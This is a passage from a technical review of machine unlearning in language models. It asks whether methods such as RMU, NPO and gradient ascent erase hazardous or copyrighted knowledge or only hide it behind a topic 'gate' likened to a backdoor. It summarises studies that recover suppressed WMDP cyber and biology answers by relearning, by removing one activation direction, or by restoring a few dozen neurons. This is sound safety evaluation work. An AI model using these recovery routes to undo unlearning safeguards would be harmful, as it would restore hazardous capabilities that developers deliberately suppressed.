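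They also argue that methods like NPO and methods like RMU do essentially the same thing. Suppose random noise $v$, with mean zero and variance $\mu$ in every direction, disturbs the hidden state of a forget text. A second-order expansion of the prediction loss $\ell$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_v[\ell(z+v)] \approx \ell(z) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

$H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the hidden state, and its trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures along all axes. The first-order term vanishes because the noise has zero mean. If the curvature is positive, as the researchers assume, the noise raises the loss on the forget text, just like gradient ascent and NPO.

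The derivation shows that noise raises the loss, but training can also raise the loss without adding noise, for example by raising the logit of "Venice" above that of "Trieste". RMU also doesn't fit the assumptions well, because it moves activations towards one large, fixed vector, whereas the derivation assumes small disturbances that cancel out on average.

Dang and colleagues propose Random Noise Augmentation (RNA) to make unlearned models less sensitive to forget words. During training, RNA adds a little random noise to the hidden representation of each retain text, while the retain loss still trains the model to produce its normal output. The model learns to behave normally on inputs whose representations are close to a retain text's, which should include many versions of that text with a stray forget word. Dang and colleagues report that RNA made models significantly more robust without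 weakening forgetting or performance on retain text.

RNA helps a user who asks an innocent question about a virus. But it does not remove stored knowledge, and it can work by making the model more accurate about when to block the topic. It therefore remedies one side effect of suppression, for people who can use the model only through its inputs and outputs.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, looked directly for such mechanisms. They took publicly available models that other developers had unlearned on WMDP-cyber and compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. They call a neuron a context-gated steering vector because it always writes along the same direction, but its coefficient depends on the text. They conclude that most of the methods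 they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Shone and Dunlap's study covered 23 models and 1,987 test questions, according to the news site Infobae. On the standard test, in which a model picks a letter from A to D, accuracy had dropped towards chance while the models kept their general performance. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

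Random guessing would put the correct answer first about a quarter of the time, so doing so for a majority of questions is good evidence that knowledge remained. But some correct answers may read more naturally than the wrong ones, which would help even a model that knew nothing about hacking. The same test on a model trained without cybersecurity texts would show how much this matters. Here the written-out answers revealed more knowledge than the letters did. Feng and colleagues found the reverse after relearning, so neither format is reliably more sensitive.

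The models that scored best by the standard measure, low accuracy on cybersecurity questions, showed the clearest signs of a gate. Some of their neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text. This activity added noise that disrupted how the model calculated its answer. Shone and Dunlap compare the mechanism to a backdoor, as Dang and colleagues had.

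Such neurons can block an answer without changing the weights that store it, because each layer of a modern transformer reads a copy of the residual stream rescaled to a roughly fixed length. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a component of 3 in the direction of "Trieste", or 30% of the total. If the gate adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to the stream, the total length rises to about 51 and the "Trieste" component is only 6% of it. Later layers then receive the same information at a fifth of its usual strength. "Trieste" might still rank slightly ahead of other towns, but choosing the right letter takes further steps that the added vector can easily disrupt. This may be one reason the two scoring formats gave such different results.

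Removing the disturbance should therefore bring many answers back. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports such a test on K-FADE and CUT. Unlearning had shifted these models' activations in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. When Shone and Dunlap removed only that direction, the correct answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

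Li and colleagues first used the name CUT for the unlearning method they released with WMDP. At the time, they wrote that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". The recovery after removing one direction suggests most of that knowledge was still in the weights.

These figures also suggest that the count of 14 understates suppression. Before the intervention, the K-FADE and CUT models ranked the correct answer first on fewer than half of the questions, so they would not be among the 14 if both results use the same set of questions. Yet most of their lost answers came back after the intervention. When the gate is strong, the answer-probability test can miss knowledge the model still has, just as the standard test can.

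In several of the models, Shone and Dunlap also restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some suppressed answers returned to first place. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the answers didn't return merely because the unlearned model became slightly more like the original.

According to 凤凰网, Shone and Dunlap's companion study tried to make a model lose 18 individual facts by changing the neurons that contributed to each one. For 15 of the facts, this took between 44 and 273 neurons, so removing one fact can require as many neurons as restoring access to many answers. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different interventions and the few dozen restored neurons may be only part of what unlearning had changed. But it supports the idea that a gate is a much smaller change than erasing a whole subject.

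### Gradient ascent and NPO fit less well

Shone and Dunlap found a different pattern in the models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, which appeared to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the output. The neurons involved were already active on all kinds of text, and unlearning had made them 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times with TAR. The damage affected other text as well as text about cybersecurity.

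This is strong evidence against a clean topic gate in those models, because a gate should not affect other text. It looks more like the first row of the table, where there is no retain penalty and most of the drop comes from the shared feature. It also fits the late changes that Hong and colleagues found. The claim that the answer first appears in the middle layers is less certain, because decoding intermediate layers can be misleading, as the logit lens was on TOFU.

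The retain loss may have been too weak to protect shared features against a forget loss whose gradient fades late or not at all. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* also points out that the retain loss measures damage only on the texts in the retain set, so it can miss damage elsewhere.

Other evidence suggests that NPO can still produce some topic-specific disruption. Dang and colleagues report sensitivity to forget words for several methods, including NPO with a retain penalty. In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, removing one direction also restored much of an NPO model's biology score. A topic gate would explain this recovery, but so would a direction that NPO added to all text. A model can also have both general damage and a partial gate.

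The topic-gate hypothesis is therefore well supported for K-FADE and methods like RMU, but only partly supported for gradient ascent and NPO. Even for the first group, the evidence doesn't show that the retain loss caused the gate. RMU's forget loss itself trains the model to disturb activations on forget text, and the 23 public models probably differed in retain set, learning rate and amount of training as well as method. A direct test would train the same model several times with the same forget loss, changing only the retain set, and check whether retain text more closely related to the forget topic makes the active neurons more specific to that topic.

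The choice of benchmark may also explain why gates appeared in the best-scoring models. A method does well on WMDP if it lowers accuracy on questions that its forget set doesn't contain while leaving general performance intact, and a broad gate can do both. Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method that really erased information might do poorly on today's tests. The commenter who predicted RMU's mechanism similarly guessed that RMU might look better than simpler methods only because WMDP's messy training texts reward unnecessary generalization.

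## How much of the stored knowledge does the forget set reach?

A forget loss applies to specific token sequences, but a model can usually produce the same fact in response to many others. Unlearning might therefore suppress a fact instead of erasing it because the forget set covers too few of the prompts that elicit it.

### One biography, several routes

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, work with invented biographies. One describes Richard Perry, an airline pilot born in Maryland in 1956, who is married to Parker Ross and has four children, Reid, Reed, Raymond and Quentin. Suppose the forget set contains only the sentence "Richard Perry's child is Reid Perry". A model that learned the biography might still reveal the relationship in other ways:

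| Route | Example | Why training on the forget sentence may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "One of Richard Perry's children is called" | Different wording activates partly different features |
| Reversed question | "Who is Reid Perry's father?" | The answer is "Richard", so lowering the logit of "Reid" has no direct effect |
| Another language | "Ein Kind von Richard Perry heißt" | Suppression carries over only partly, as Xiang and colleagues found with Turkish |
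| Inference | Quentin's father is Richard, and Reid's brother is Quentin | Neither of these facts is in the forget set |

The reversed question may also depend on different weights. In the account of recall described earlier, early layers assemble a person's attributes at the name in the prompt, so the forget sentence uses what the model has stored for Richard, while the reversed question uses what it has stored for Reid.

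The ten-weight example shows how far a change carries over to a prompt with the same answer. If the forget sentence produces activations $a$ and another prompt produces $a'$, the smallest change that lowers the first logit by $d$ lowers the second by

$$d\,\frac{a \cdot a'}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the new prompt activates all ten fact features, but activates the shared feature at 3 instead of 10. The answer's logit then drops by only 40/110, or 36%, as much as it did on the forget sentence. It falls from 10 to 6.4 instead of to 0.

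### Facts learned in one wording or several

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri tested whether the wording of the training data affects later unlearning. They fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 invented people and, in a parallel experiment, on facts about TOFU's fictional authors. In some versions every fact appeared in one wording, while in others the forget facts, the retain facts or both appeared in three wordings. They then used gradient ascent or task vectors to unlearn the forget facts, with one or three new wordings of each fact in the forget set.

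Their score compares how fast the forget facts and the retain facts become less probable, in wordings that neither training nor unlearning had used. It is 0.5 if both decline at the same rate, and higher if the forget facts decline faster. These are results for Llama2-7B, with every retain fact learned in one wording:

| Forget facts learned in | Gradient ascent, 1 / 3 wordings in forget set | Task vectors, 1 / 3 wordings in forget set |
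|---|---|---|
| One wording | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.69 |
| Three wordings | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.65 |

Facts that the model had learned in three wordings were harder to unlearn selectively than facts it had learned in one. This fits the idea of redundant routes, but training used the same number of passes through the data in both cases, so the model also saw three times as many examples of each three-wording fact. Repetition alone could explain the difference.

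Another result fits less well. Unlearning was more selective when all the facts appeared in three wordings than when they all appeared in one. The researchers suggest that varied wording makes the model store facts in a more structured way. Varied wording may also make the retained facts harder to disrupt, which would raise the score even if the forget facts were no easier to remove.

Mixing forget and retain facts in one passage had a larger effect. When the training texts were full biographies and the researchers targeted only one or a few facts in each, the score was close to 0.5 in almost every setting. At that score, removing Reid from Richard Perry's biography would damage the rest of the biography about as much as the targeted fact. Unlearning whole biographies worked better, as did giving each fact its own sentence. These scores don't measure whether the forgotten facts were still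 in the weights.

### Finding the texts to forget

With invented biographies, researchers know exactly which texts the model learned each fact from, but someone who wants a model to stop reciting a song usually doesn't know which texts it learned the song from. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) calls the search for suitable texts "forget set curation". Its benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 hit songs and 50 books.

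In one training corpus, exact 25-word matches covered 56% of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and five-word matches covered 94%. The matching text was spread over at least 147 documents. Lines from the song also appear in a code file, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Some of the wording can be older than the work itself. For example, a recent song by The Weeknd quotes a 1910 poem.

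CleanSlate divides each work into 100-character passages, each paired with the 100 characters that follow. It counts a continuation as extractable if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.001. Jha and colleagues tried to remove 50 works from each of six models, using forget sets collected from training corpora with standard search tools. With SimNPO, the number of extractable passages fell by only about 21% on average for those works, and by 23% to 26% for works they had not tried to remove.

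Incomplete forget sets only partly explain this weak result. In three of the models, unlearning with forget sets from a keyword search reduced extractable passages by 10.5% with SimNPO and by 98.2% with UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate the original model with the correct token's logit lowered. UNDIAL's effect spread much further from the same texts, but it also removed 83.5% of the extractable passages from other works.

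### Facts that follow from other facts

Even a search that found every statement of a fact would leave the facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, defined a stricter goal. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $U$ the facts that unlearning removes, and $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ everything that follows from the remaining facts under a set of rules $R$. The model has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if

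$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

Suppose a model stores four facts: Richard's child is Reid, Reid's father is Richard, Quentin's father is Richard, and Reid's brother is Quentin. To unlearn the first fact deeply, the model must also lose the second, which is the same relationship reversed, and either the third or the fourth, because those two together imply the first. This gives two minimal deep unlearning sets, each with three facts.

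The researchers measure recall, the share of a minimal set that the method removed, and use whichever set gives the highest share. A method that removes only the target has a recall of 1/3 here. They also measure accuracy on the facts outside that set.

The benchmark, later named Eval-DU, has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for family relationships. In tests on four models, gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and a method called Who's Harry Potter could all remove a single target fact with little other damage. When the goal was deep unlearning of that fact, they either left too many supporting facts in place or removed more than 20% of the irrelevant ones. The methods did better on larger models.

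*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes a way to choose the supporting facts automatically. It maps the routes by which a particular model could reconstruct the target, including implicit associations, and looks for a minimal set of facts whose removal would break every verified route. An existing unlearning method can then use these facts as its forget set.

However, a model's ability to deduce a fact is a different problem from suppression. A model retrained without the sentence about Richard's child could make the same deduction, so deep unlearning requires more than matching a retrained model.

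### Recovering some facts by retraining on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses a test built on facts that are nearly impossible to deduce from one another, such as the exact years of historical events. Knowing when other organizations were founded doesn't help someone work out whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949.

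They defined removal in terms of information. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the answer is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

This means that someone with full access to the weights can do no better than guess.

To test this, they unlearned all the facts, then retrained the model on 628 of them (set $T$) and tested it on the other 157 (set $V$). Retraining on $T$ could bring back the answers in $V$ if unlearning had only taught the model to avoid such questions, but not if it had removed the answers, since $T$ does not contain them. If the facts are independent, this test separates recall from new learning better than a test on related questions does.

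The experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion weights and three sets of facts from pretraining: years of events, school and university subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. Deeb and Roger unlearned them with gradient difference, RMU or training on incorrect answers, choosing settings that cost at most 5% of the retain accuracy. They then calculated a recovery rate:

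$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

The rate was above 88% for every method. It somewhat overstates the knowledge because it also counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, a rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 62%, or about four-fifths of the original's margin over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

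The forget set included the held-out facts, so these answers survived even though unlearning had targeted them. But it stated the facts in plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Gradient difference worked best when unlearning, retraining and testing all used multiple-choice questions and the loss covered only the answers. Roger says in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the work, that the format mostly didn't change the conclusions. Retraining often recovered the facts even when unlearning left out the retain loss, which agrees with the ten-weight example.

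Facts added by fine-tuning behaved differently. Deeb and Roger taught the model randomly generated birth dates for invented people and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. A model that had never learned the dates reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so a recovery rate below 35% is close to no recovery if the original model knew nearly all of the dates.

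The first version of this dataset gave some people two birthdays, and the facts seemed recoverable. The contrast appeared only after a reviewer noticed the problem and the researchers corrected it.

The low recovery could also mean that the model suppressed each birthday separately, so that retraining on some didn't restore the others. Deeb and Roger tested this by teaching birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and using only the second half to unlearn them, so the facts must still have been in the first half. The retain set contained other people's birthdays, which should have encouraged suppression of individual dates. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. Retraining can therefore reveal fairly selective suppression, though perhaps not every form of it.

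A fact may appear in many documents and contexts during pretraining but in only a few during fine-tuning. The model may therefore store pretrained facts redundantly, which could explain why they were harder to remove. The results with three wordings offer some support for this explanation, but Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

A commenter on Roger's post proposed instead that random birthdays have nothing in common, so the model stores each one separately and unlearning can remove it cleanly. A reply pointed out that exact years also seem isolated, yet they were recovered about as readily as the WMDP and MMLU facts. Mixing invented facts into a pretraining corpus would help separate these explanations. Until someone runs that experiment, success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can erase what a model learned in pretraining.

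### What loosely related text brings back

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* used relearning texts that contained no direct answers to the test questions. For WMDP, they were general passages based on public articles. For a Harry Potter excerpt that a model had memorized, they were general facts about the main characters, with none of the excerpt's wording. A language model scored the WMDP answers from 1 to 10, and word overlap with the original measured recovery of the excerpt:

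| Unlearning method | WMDP answers, before → after relearning | Harry Potter excerpt, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.92 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 → 6.20 | 0.19 → 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 → 6.13 | 0.23 → 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 2.19 → 6.14 | 0.01 → 0.51 |
| NPO | 1.29 → 4.97 | 0.03 → 0.72 |
| SCRUB | 1.06 → 5.87 | 0.03 → 0.44 |

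The WMDP results are hard to interpret because three of the relearned models scored above the original. They may have learned something new from the public articles, or the articles may have made their answers read better. The Harry Potter results are stronger evidence of suppression, because a model can't learn the exact wording of a passage from general facts about Hermione. That test used only 15 passages, but NPO's recovery to 0.72 is large.

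A simpler experiment shows how retraining on one piece of text can bring back another. Researchers trained Llama-2-7B on lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" also became more likely, although it wasn't in the retraining data. After 17 steps, the pair returned in every test if the original lists had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests if three times, and in none if once.

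The forget loss made both names less probable but did not remove the association between them. Retraining on other English names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and retraining on gibberish did so in 9%. Closely related text therefore helps most, but it isn't always necessary. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* also reports that school mathematics raised the biology scores of several models.

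### Would a complete forget set erase the knowledge?

Unlearning with a forget set that covered every route to a fact would stop the model from giving the answer by any of them. Whether it would also erase the fact depends on what the routes have in common, as two extensions of the ten-weight example show.

In one, every route has its own ten fact weights, but all routes activate the same shared feature at 10. In the other, all routes use the same ten fact weights, but each has a different strongly active feature. If the forget set covers $n$ routes and training makes the smallest change that lowers the answer's logit by 10 on all of them, each fact weight falls by $1/(10n+1)$ in the first case and by $n/(n+10)$ in the second:

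| Routes covered | Fact weights left, separate copies and one shared feature | Fact weights left, one copy and separate features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Wider coverage leads to erasure only when each route to a stored fact must be blocked separately, because changing the fact itself then becomes easier than blocking every route. If the routes share a weight, lowering that weight blocks them all and leaves the stored copies almost unchanged. A topic gate would have much the same effect, because it can respond to the topic in any wording.

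The clearest experimental evidence comes from image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) unlearned specific training images and later tested the models on those same images, so the forget set covered everything tested. Accuracy on the images was about 50% after unlearning but rose to nearly 100% after further training on the retain set alone. A model retrained from scratch without the images stayed at 50%. The result held across many unlearning methods. Unlearning can therefore fail to erase knowledge even when the forget set covers all of it, though a language model can retrieve a fact in more ways than a classifier can retrieve an image's label.

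The evidence from language models supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Deeb and Roger's forget sets included every tested fact, but not every way of asking about it. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri found that using three wordings in the forget set instead of one improved gradient ascent's score by only 0.01 to 0.02, though three wordings are far from complete coverage.

Jha and colleagues came closest to a complete forget set by applying SimNPO to all the passages that CleanSlate would test. The number of extractable passages fell by 99.4% for the requested works, but it also fell by 86.3% for other works. Phrases that many songs and books share may explain some of this overlap. But losses this broad suggest that the models had largely stopped reproducing memorized text in general, as a shared shortcut would cause them to do. They did not run a relearning test, so the requested passages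 may still be in the weights.

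## Why does training stop before the knowledge is gone?

Training on a forget set that covers every way of asking for a fact still won't erase the fact if training ends too soon. Hiding a fact usually takes a smaller change to the weights than erasing it, and developers mostly decide when to stop by checking whether the model still gives the answer, so training tends to stop once the fact is hidden.

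### How developers choose a stopping point

Most unlearning runs are short, like the ten-pass runs on TOFU described earlier, and use low learning rates. Researchers typically try several settings or save several checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training). They then keep the model that has forgotten most among those that still work acceptably. If $F$ is the score on forget questions, $U$ is utility, $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\delta$ is the share of utility they are willing to lose, the rule is

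$$\min_\theta F(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta) \geq (1-\delta)\,U(\theta_0)$$

Deeb and Roger allowed a 5% loss of retain accuracy. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, instead ended each run once the prediction loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by a fixed percentage. They set this limit at 0.1% for their own method but raised it to 3% for gradient difference and for Circuit Breakers, which disturbs internal activations, because neither had lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by more than one percentage point at 0.1%.

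The forget score soon reaches chance. After that, removing more knowledge doesn't improve the score, and every further step may reduce the model's utility. TOFU's forget quality can even fall with further training if the answers become less probable than they are under the retrained reference model, whether or not the stored facts have been erased.

The ten-weight example shows how much can remain when the score reaches chance. Take the version in which the retain loss holds the shared weight at 0, and a topic feature has an activation of 5 on text about athletes. Suppose "Trieste" competes with three other towns whose logits are all 0:

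| Drop in the logit of "Trieste" | Probability of "Trieste" | Each fact weight | Drop on text about other athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.43 | 14.3 |
| 35 | almost 0 | 0 | 25 |

A developer who stops at chance leaves 71% of each fact weight in place. Continuing to a drop of 35 would erase the fact, but the model would then almost never name Trieste as any athlete's home town. This would not show up in measured utility, because the retain set in the example contains no athletes. Without a retain loss, erasure would require using the shared feature so heavily that a utility floor would end the run long before the fact was erased.

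With NPO, the fading weight also means that later steps may change little even if the developer keeps training.

Models with the same forget score can differ greatly in how much knowledge they recover. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, reports that NPO and RMU both brought a score for knowledge of the forget texts close to zero. Brief relearning then raised it by 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU, compared with 0.05 for the target model that unlearning was supposed to match. Selecting models by their scores before relearning could not have distinguished them. When Lee, Kim and Jo also used their activation patching score to choose settings, they picked a higher learning rate for NPO, which is consistent with the idea that ordinary selection favours shallow changes.

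### Pushing unlearning much further

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested what happens with higher learning rates and more unlearning requests. Each request brings a new forget set, which the model has to unlearn on top of the earlier ones. They then gave the model a limited amount of further training and checked what returned. Let $E(\theta, T)$ be the accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ on tasks $T$, and let $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ be the original, unlearned and relearned weights. The losses after unlearning and after relearning are

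$$\Delta_u(T) = E(\theta_0,T) - E(\theta_u,T), \qquad \Delta_r(T) = E(\theta_0,T) - E(\theta_r,T)$$

Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the forget and the retain tasks. It is reversible if $\Delta_r$ on the forget tasks is close to zero. These two distinctions give four regimes, and the desirable one is irreversible and non-catastrophic. Xu and colleagues set no exact thresholds and note that the boundaries depend on the method and the task.

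They also measured how far unlearning had moved the model's internal representations:

- PCA similarity uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. It is the cosine similarity between a layer's main direction before and after unlearning.
- PCA shift is how far the layer's average activation moves along the original model's two main directions. Averaging the length of this movement over layers gives the mean PCA distance.
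- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations, with 1 meaning nearly identical.
- Fisher information, estimated from squared gradients, measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

The main experiments used Yi-6B and forget sets of arXiv abstracts and GitHub code. After a single unlearning request at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, gradient ascent cut forget accuracy from 78.9% to 65.4%, while NPO cut it by less than three points. The four measures showed only minor changes after gradient ascent, and relearning often restored most of the accuracy. Xu and colleagues call this reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, though gradient ascent also lowered retain accuracy by 11.5 points.

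Repeated requests had much larger effects. In these runs, relearning used all the forget sets together:

| Method | Learning rate | Requests | Forget accuracy, unlearned → relearned | Retain accuracy, unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 100 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 100 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
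| Gradient ascent | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 6 | 36.3% → 70.5% | 36.1% → 58.7% |
| Gradient ascent | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 100 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| NPO | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 100 | 51.0% → 82.7% | 52.3% → 65.5% |
| NPO | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 6 | 71.6% → 71.2% | 59.4% → 59.4% |
| NPO | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 100 | 37.8% → 57.0% | 37.9% → 45.6% |

With 100 requests, raising the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ changed the collapse under gradient ascent from reversible to irreversible. At the higher rate, raising the number of requests from 6 to 100 did the same. A model that collapsed reversibly and one that collapsed irreversibly both had very low accuracy before relearning, but their mean PCA distances on forget text were 11.5 and 133. Relearning reduced these distances to 1.4 and 105, so the distance before relearning was some indication of which model would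 recover.

The recovered forget accuracy is weak evidence of suppression because the models were tested on the same texts they had just relearned, with no retrained model for comparison. Training on the test texts may also explain why some models ended above their original accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a beneficial side effect of unlearning. The return of retain accuracy from 6.2% to 65.0% is stronger evidence, because the models weren't relearning the retain texts. Most of the general ability that gradient ascent had disrupted must still have been there.

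Xu and colleagues cite NPO with six requests at the higher rate as an easily reversed loss, but in that row of their table, relearning did not raise accuracy at all.

To explain the regimes, they treat unlearning as adding a change $E_i$ to each layer's weights $W_i$. The change in the output is then roughly a sum of terms containing one $E_i$, plus terms containing two, and so on. A 32-layer network has 32 single terms and 496 pairs. If every change has relative size $\epsilon$ and all the effects add up, the pairs contribute $15.5\,\epsilon$ times as much as the single terms, or 1.6% at $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 78% at $\epsilon = 0.05$. This explains why damage can grow abruptly, but not why it would be permanent, because an equally large change in the opposite direction would undo it.

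Xu and colleagues found one apparent case of irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, using gradient difference with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. After 50 requests, forget accuracy was 37.8%, and relearning on half the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In another run, relearning on unrelated data raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. But neither test used any of the forget set, and in the main experiments a tenth of it was enough to restore performance. The first WAGLE model also had a mean PCA distance of 11.8, close to the 11.5 of the gradient-ascent model that recovered fully after training on the forget sets. The choice of relearning data may therefore explain much of the difference in recovery. Retain accuracy also fell by 9.6 and 14.1 points in the two WAGLE runs, which are large drops for forgetting classed as non-catastrophic.

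### Recoverable or broadly damaged

Each request adds new material to forget, so the number of requests doesn't measure the length of training. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead followed individual runs over time. They studied six methods, including gradient ascent and NPO with retain terms, on news articles, the Harry Potter books and hazardous biology from WMDP.

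Their analysis starts from the prompt. To measure how much a word or word fragment $x_i$ contributes to an answer $y$, they remove it and see how far the answer's average log-probability per token falls:

$$C(x_i,y) = LP(x,y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\},y)$$

The key tokens are those with the largest positive contributions. After unlearning, a model's key tokens largely matched the original ones on 69.6% of the news questions it still answered correctly and 35.4% of those it now got wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on these tokens. But part of the gap may come from the method of identifying key tokens, because the key tokens after unlearning are those that support the new answer, and different words would naturally support a different answer.

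They then changed only the wording of the prompt, not the weights, and counted how many lost answers they recovered. On average, they recovered 51% for news, 31% for the books and 54% for WMDP. The WMDP figure is hard to interpret because the researchers tried several prompts per question. If one correct answer counted as a recovery, a model guessing independently among four options would succeed within three tries 58% of the time. Guessing is a much less likely explanation for the news and book results, because those questions had no answer options.

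Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of training length by starting from recommended settings, training for slightly more epochs than recommended, and saving five checkpoints per run. They measured each checkpoint's recovery rate and its destructive rate, the share of answers that were irrelevant or nonsensical. NPO with a KL penalty began with high recovery and little destruction. As training continued, recovery fell and destruction rose, with a partial compromise in between. RMU did less damage, but its recovery rate was harder to reduce. No method came close to zero on both measures, which the researchers call the dilemma of unlearning.

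They attribute the damage to a loss that penalizes every token in the forget text, including common words such as "get" that the model needs in all kinds of text. A model that responds to every prompt with nonsense will fail to give the forgotten answer however the prompt is worded, so the falling recovery rate doesn't show that the later checkpoints had lost more of the targeted knowledge.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found a similar trade-off between forgetting and utility when comparing finished models. On a test that requires combining several facts, the PALU method scored 93.0% for forgetting and 87.1% for resistance to recovery, but it kept half of the original model's performance on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. RMU kept 99.2% of its utility but scored poorly on forgetting.

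### Does longer training remove more, or only break more?

If early stopping causes suppression, further training should make the knowledge harder to recover even when the model's general abilities stay the same. Alternatively, later training may mostly damage those abilities, so recovery becomes harder only as the model gets worse.

The closest test supports the alternative. Sondej and Yang continued 50 unlearning runs past the point where the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, then gave every model the same further training on other facts from the same field. Accuracy on the forgotten questions rose again, but no higher than it had been at that point. The further training therefore reversed most of the later forgetting but left the earlier forgetting in place. They attribute the reversible part to easily repaired damage to shared representations, as Sondej's group had in its earlier experiments.

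Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held, so it is less of a natural boundary than it seems. Longer training also came with greater damage in these runs, so the result cannot show what longer training would do without the damage.

In a further experiment, they let their own method continue until the loss had risen by 1%, but resistance to relearning improved very little. They reject the explanation that accuracy had already reached chance and could fall no further, because the model's probability of generating the harmful answers kept falling. But the falling probability shows only that training was still suppressing the answers, as in the lower rows of the ten-weight table.

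Even after 409 passes through the data, the selected gradient-difference run on hazardous biology left the model far less resistant to relearning than the paper's own method did after 16. With Circuit Breakers, the retain loss abruptly undid earlier forgetting during a single run.

Pushing accuracy below chance can even make suppressed knowledge easier to detect. For example, Yang and colleagues found that correct answers ranked consistently low in some later layers after gradient difference.

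None of these studies varied training length alone. A better test would apply the same forget loss for, say, 5, 20, 80 and 320 passes and adjust the retain loss so that all the models had equal utility on broad tests outside the retain set. Each model and a retrained reference would then go through the same relearning on data that doesn't contain the answers. If the unlearned models' extra recovery over the reference shrank as the runs got longer, early stopping would be part of the cause. If it stayed the same, the alternative would be more likely. The comparison should also include a model with similar general damage but no training on the forget set, since damage alone might slow relearning.

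Matching utility would be difficult with gradient ascent. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that its loss is unbounded, which makes longer training increasingly harmful. Other objectives allow much longer runs. In *SHRED*, utility on TOFU stayed within 0.02 for tens of thousands of steps after the method converged. The paper also tested whether forget passages remain distinguishable from unseen text, and small-batch runs moved from the original model's level to the target's over roughly 10,000 steps. This is the nearest existing evidence that long training can help without a corresponding loss of utility, but the test measures traces of training in the model's behaviour, not how much knowledge relearning would recover after each length of training.

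## Can a better objective remove the knowledge?

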